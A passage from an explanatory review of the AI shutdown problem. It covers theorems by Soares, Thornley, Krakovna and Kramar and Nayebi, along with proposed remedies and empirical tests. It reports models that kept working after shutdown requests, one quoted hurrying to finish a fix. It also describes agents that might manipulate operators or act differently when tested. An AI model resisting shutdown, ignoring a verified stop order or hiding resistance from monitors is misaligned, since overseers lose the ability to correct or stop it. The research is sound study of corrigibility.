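It could instead give up 1 point to disable the button, which leaves it with a guaranteed 9. That is better whenever s is below 5. Or it could make sure that the programmers press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, and collect s, which is better whenever s is above 10. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can give up reward to make a press less or more likely. They point out that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed.

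In this example, any value of s between 5 and 10 removes both temptations, but only because disabling the button reduces the agent's payoff. If it didn't, s would have to be exactly 10. And if the agent then found a way to make its normal goal worth 20, a reward of 10 for shutdown would be too low again. The designer therefore has to keep the two values equal as the agent learns, a technique called utility indifference. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button. Nayebi adds that such methods don't ensure honesty or make the agent's successors accept shutdown.

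Soares and colleagues also reject two simpler remedies. One is to add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Such an agent, if told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, might be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

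The theorems show that one way of combining two goals fails if the designer picks the wrong number. None of this proves that corrigibility is impossible, and the paper leaves the problem "wide-open".

### Thornley's six premises

The agent in those theorems maximises expected utility, meaning it gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has a similar result for a wider class of agents. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these options affect only the probability of a press. He proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

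The proof needs six premises about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided among prospects that it finds equally good.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
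- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

The first five are familiar from decision theory, although philosophers have disputed several of them. Only the sixth is about shutdown.

This theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference either way, so Thornley adds two more. One suggests that agents able to tell outcomes apart well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The other concerns patience, which agents need for long projects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day and values each day's point at 90 per cent of the previous day's. Everything from tomorrow onwards is worth 9 points to it today. If it values each day's point at 99 per cent of the previous day's, the same future is worth 99 points. The more patient agent would therefore sacrifice up to eleven times as many points to avoid a button press that was otherwise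 certain tomorrow.

Thornley treats the premises as a list of things to change, since an agent that is sure to leave the shutdown button alone must break at least one of them. He doesn't conclude that nobody can build a useful agent that accepts shutdown. But on a first look, he found no premise that clearly met both conditions: developers could train a useful agent to break it, and breaking it would help.

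### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof and does not dispute the first five premises. He objects that the agent in the theorem chooses before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, he says, would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that something is wrong. Also, an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same, which violates the sixth premise.

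The effect of a shutdown request on the agent depends on how reliable it thinks such requests are. Suppose it thinks its plan has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. It values success at 10 points, disaster at −1,000 and shutdown at 0, so it wants to go ahead. If it believes that people would request a shutdown in 90 per cent of disasters and only 5 per cent of other cases, a request should raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to about 1.8 per cent, which makes shutting down the better choice. But if it believes that people would make the request in 20 per cent of other cases, its estimate rises only to about 0.4 per cent and it still wants to go ahead. The request also wouldn't make shutdown the better choice for an agent that doesn't mind the disaster, like the one that is happy to drug people.

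Thornley had partly anticipated this. He agrees that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted it to, but he thinks training such an agent could remain difficult, and he wants a shutdown button that works even if that training fails. Thorstad answers that falling short of full alignment is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

That is a fair answer to the argument Thorstad is examining, in which the theorem is used to show that AI threatens human survival. That argument needs evidence that future agents will care very little about what people want. A developer worried about smaller accidents can assume much less. The agent that expected frequent false alarms kept running even though it shared its overseers' view of disaster and was merely overconfident.

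### Counting the goals that fit the training

Thorstad's reply depends on which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to work this out by counting goals, starting from the fact that many goals can fit the same training. For example, other researchers trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

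Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or go somewhere else. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. Suppose there is one such state, a room, and repeated visits are worth ten times as much as a single visit. If the agent's goal gives 12 points for shutdown and 1 for a visit to the room, the agent shuts down, because repeated visits would give it only 10 points. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives 1 point and repeated visits give 120, so the agent stays on. The agent saw neither state in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

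With nine rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has nine swapped versions that don't. In general, with n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

To turn this count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit it. They call this a simplifying assumption and list several others. The agent must learn a goal and care enough about the distant future. It must be unable to return from the new situation to anything it saw in training. No reward can be negative, and this condition matters. If the agent lost 1 point for each visit to the room and 3 for shutting down, it would lose 10 points by staying and only 3 by stopping. Swapping the two values would change those losses to 30 and 1, so the agent would shut down in both cases.

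Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because they have learned not to steal other things. If the assumption held, a goal that favours stealing the snake would be as likely as one that favours walking away. He points out that current models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the earlier theorems that Krakovna and Kramar built on, arguing that we learn little about how an agent will behave from what it would do under most rearrangements of its values.

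The best reply is that there can be a danger even if the likelihoods aren't equal, and the CoinRun agent did learn the wrong goal. But the size of the danger depends entirely on the likelihoods. If training makes a goal that accepts shutdown 1,000 times as likely as each of its nine swapped versions, the chance of getting one of those nine instead is less than 1 per cent. We can't find that factor by counting goals. Developers can probably raise it by including shutdown requests in training, so that a real request resembles something the agent has already seen.

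### One reward or five

Nayebi blames the practice of training an agent on a single reward. He presents a no-go theorem that no agent maximising one stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments have three features:

- Shutting down pays nothing from then on.
- The agent can rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could earn honestly.
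- Some states that people regard as catastrophic pay a positive reward.

Suppose honest work earns at most 1 point a step, and the agent gives each step's reward 90 per cent of the weight of the previous step's. Honest work is then worth at most 10 points in total, shutdown is worth 0, and rewriting the reward to 3 points a step is worth 30. The agent therefore rewrites its reward and never chooses to shut down.

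The conclusion comes mostly from the premises. The agent gets no reward for shutting down, even when someone has asked it to, and it is rewarded for catastrophes, so it would be surprising if it were corrigible. A designer could instead subtract 100 points for every step the agent takes after a shutdown request. The agent's incentive to rewrite its reward is harder to remove, because rewriting also deletes any later penalties.

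Nayebi avoids the theorem by giving the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority. It should wait for approval before acting, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do its task. Each objective has a highest and a lowest possible score. Strict priority normally means that no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. In Nayebi's proof, however, the agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

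If the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest irreversible effect scores −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy his conditions. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points and can gain at most 19 on the other objectives. An agent that lies loses 12 points and can gain at most 7. An agent that maximises this weighted sum, which is a single reward, therefore waits for approval and tells the truth.

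Nayebi's agent therefore still has a single reward, but one that takes requests into account and does not favor catastrophes. He also proves the result in a one-round game where the agent cannot rewrite its reward, which leaves out the hardest problem in the no-go theorem. Separate objectives do have a practical advantage, because developers can test each one and choose the weights deliberately. If people's ratings of obedience, honesty and usefulness all go into one learned score, nobody knows which will take priority when they conflict.

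*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving some objectives strict priority over others, rather than just larger weights. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-priority good adds up to a higher-priority one. In a single round with bounded scores, suitable weights lead the agent to act as it would under strict priority, as shown above. Over many rounds, however, weights can let small gains on a low-priority objective accumulate until they outweigh one loss on a high-priority objective.

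Nayebi extends his guarantee to many rounds by requiring that the advantage of a safe action now exceed anything that could follow from it later. He accepts that larger weights alone can achieve this only if the agent values each round at less than half the one before. Such an agent would give a reward ten rounds away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, so it would be useless for long projects. For more patient agents, he suggests capping the size of rewards, which is called clipping. But capping every reward at the same level also limits the advantage of the safe action, so the condition still fails. The condition rests on a cautious estimate of what might happen later, and a better proof might relax it. For now, the guarantee doesn't cover patient agents, as we would expect from Thornley's theorem on patience.

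The guarantee also allows for errors in what the agent has learned. With the weights above and perfect planning, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 points, the chance of an unsafe step in one round is at most about 13 per cent. Wider gaps between the weights would lower that figure. Nayebi's summary mentions mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but his theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history. This matters because a learned score can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases, which a strong optimiser is likely to find.

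Even if everything works, the agent has to wait for approval before every action. If each approval takes 30 seconds, a job with 1,000 actions needs more than eight hours of approvals. The overseer also has to judge well. Nayebi describes a perfectly corrigible agent that does harm because its overseer always says yes. To guarantee a benefit, he borrows the condition from *Human Control* (2023) that the overseer refuses whenever the expected result is worse than shutdown. *Human Control* also distinguishes between an agent deciding to obey and the agent and all its subagents actually stopping.

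### No preference between long and short lives

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that a useful agent must care whether it keeps running. Thornley (2025) calls such an agent a POST-agent, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a complete history of what the agent does and what happens to it. A POST-agent prefers four coins to three in a run of ten steps, but has no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run. Preventing shutdown would mainly lengthen its run, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to prevent it.

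Thornley needs the agent to have a "preferential gap" between short and long runs, meaning that it prefers neither and a small improvement to one doesn't change that. Indifference isn't enough. If the agent were indifferent between three coins in a short run and five in a long one, one extra coin in the short run would make it prefer the short run, and it would try to cause its own shutdown. People seem to have preferential gaps too. Someone torn between careers in law and music may remain torn after hearing that the law firm pays slightly more. An agent with such gaps can't put all outcomes on one scale, so it isn't the kind of agent that Soares and colleagues studied.

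To train agents like this, Thornley changes the reward so that they choose randomly between runs of different lengths. In a forum post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, he argues that random choice indicates a lack of preference, and that his method largely avoids the usual ways training produces the wrong goals. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have since tested the idea in gridworlds, small grids of squares on which an agent collects coins. The agent can make a run last longer by stepping on a certain square. Their reward, DReST, shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length.

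Thorstad explains that they measure neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is how random the agent's choice of run length is, in bits. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

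This is a success for the training method, but the step from random choice to a lack of preference is a bridge claim. DReST rewards variety, so an agent that wanted as much reward as possible would also vary its choices. It would look the same in the grid as an agent with no preference, but the two might behave differently once the reward stopped.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad uses one of these grids to illustrate the safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to obtain a safety property. The game lasts two steps, but an agent that presses the button gets three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, 25 per cent fewer. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it always collects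 as many coins as the length of the run allows.

The neutral agent loses a larger share of the available coins as extra time becomes more valuable. If the long game offered 100 coins, the agent would average 50.5, about half of what was available. It can't lose more than half with only two lengths, but with ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, it would lose about 90 per cent.

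Thorstad compares the neutral agent, which treats the length of its run as given, to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. That reasoning ignores the effect of paying on whether he goes to jail. Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

Some of this loss is intended. The agent misses coins it could have collected by postponing its own shutdown, and a developer who wants them collected can give the agent more time. The loss is harder to justify when an ordinary action also affects how long the agent runs. A delivery robot with these preferences would have no reason to recharge its battery if a flat battery counted as the end of a run. The designer would have to distinguish running out of power from being switched off, and similar distinctions may be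 hard to draw in more complex cases.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how strongly agents would resist shutdown without it.

### Models that keep working

Thorstad describes the most thorough early test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

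Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried a clearer version, which also told models how to let the shutdown happen. All three models they tested stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied when the request came after they had finished the maths. This suggests that the models had resisted to finish the task, not because they valued their own survival.

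None of the theorems requires an agent to value survival for its own sake, so an agent that resists shutdown because it wants to finish some sums is doing what they predict. However, the follow-up supports Thorstad's point about requests, because a clear instruction changed what the models did while the task stayed the same. It is still unknown whether models would still follow such instructions if training had given them a strong goal of their own.

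Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to continue from there. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

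Most models nearly always stopped. Across the three sets of tasks, they failed to comply with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of requests. The highest rates came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a shutdown request, which the agent should ignore, in a file or database result it had to read.

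| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

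The theorems assume that the right people control the shutdown button, so they don't cover the problem shown in the last two columns. Without a way to check who was asking, Gemini stopped for almost anyone, while Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored their own operators. The signature check cut Fable 5's failures on these tasks from 23 per cent to zero, so many of them probably came from doubt about the request.

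In the recordings of real developers at work, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain every failure. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

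### Testing a premise instead of a theorem

Thornley's theorem is about what an agent will do if it meets six conditions and has a certain preference, so no such test can refute it. A model that stops on request lacks the preference or breaks a condition in that situation. Knowing this is useful because the dispute between Thornley and Thorstad is mostly about whether real agents meet the conditions. The models tested so far usually stop when asked, even if a task is unfinished.

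The results are much weaker evidence about agents that would hide their resistance. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as perfectly compliant. Thornley's agent does something similar when it acts before anyone presses the button. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate how likely each conversation was to be an evaluation. Conversations built from benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. Those built from real developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use.

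Rare failures could also remain. Fable 5's failure rate of 0.0 per cent comes from 3,000 Terminal-Bench tests on only 50 tasks, so its true rate could be one in 1,000 or higher.

All the goals in these tests came from the prompt, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's result is about goals that an agent acquires in training, possibly without its developers' knowledge. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have harmful goals, and putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where an agent could tamper with it. If a model with a motive and an opportunity to tamper left the mechanism alone, that would be much better evidence against the theorems' relevance than a model that stops fixing a bug when told to.
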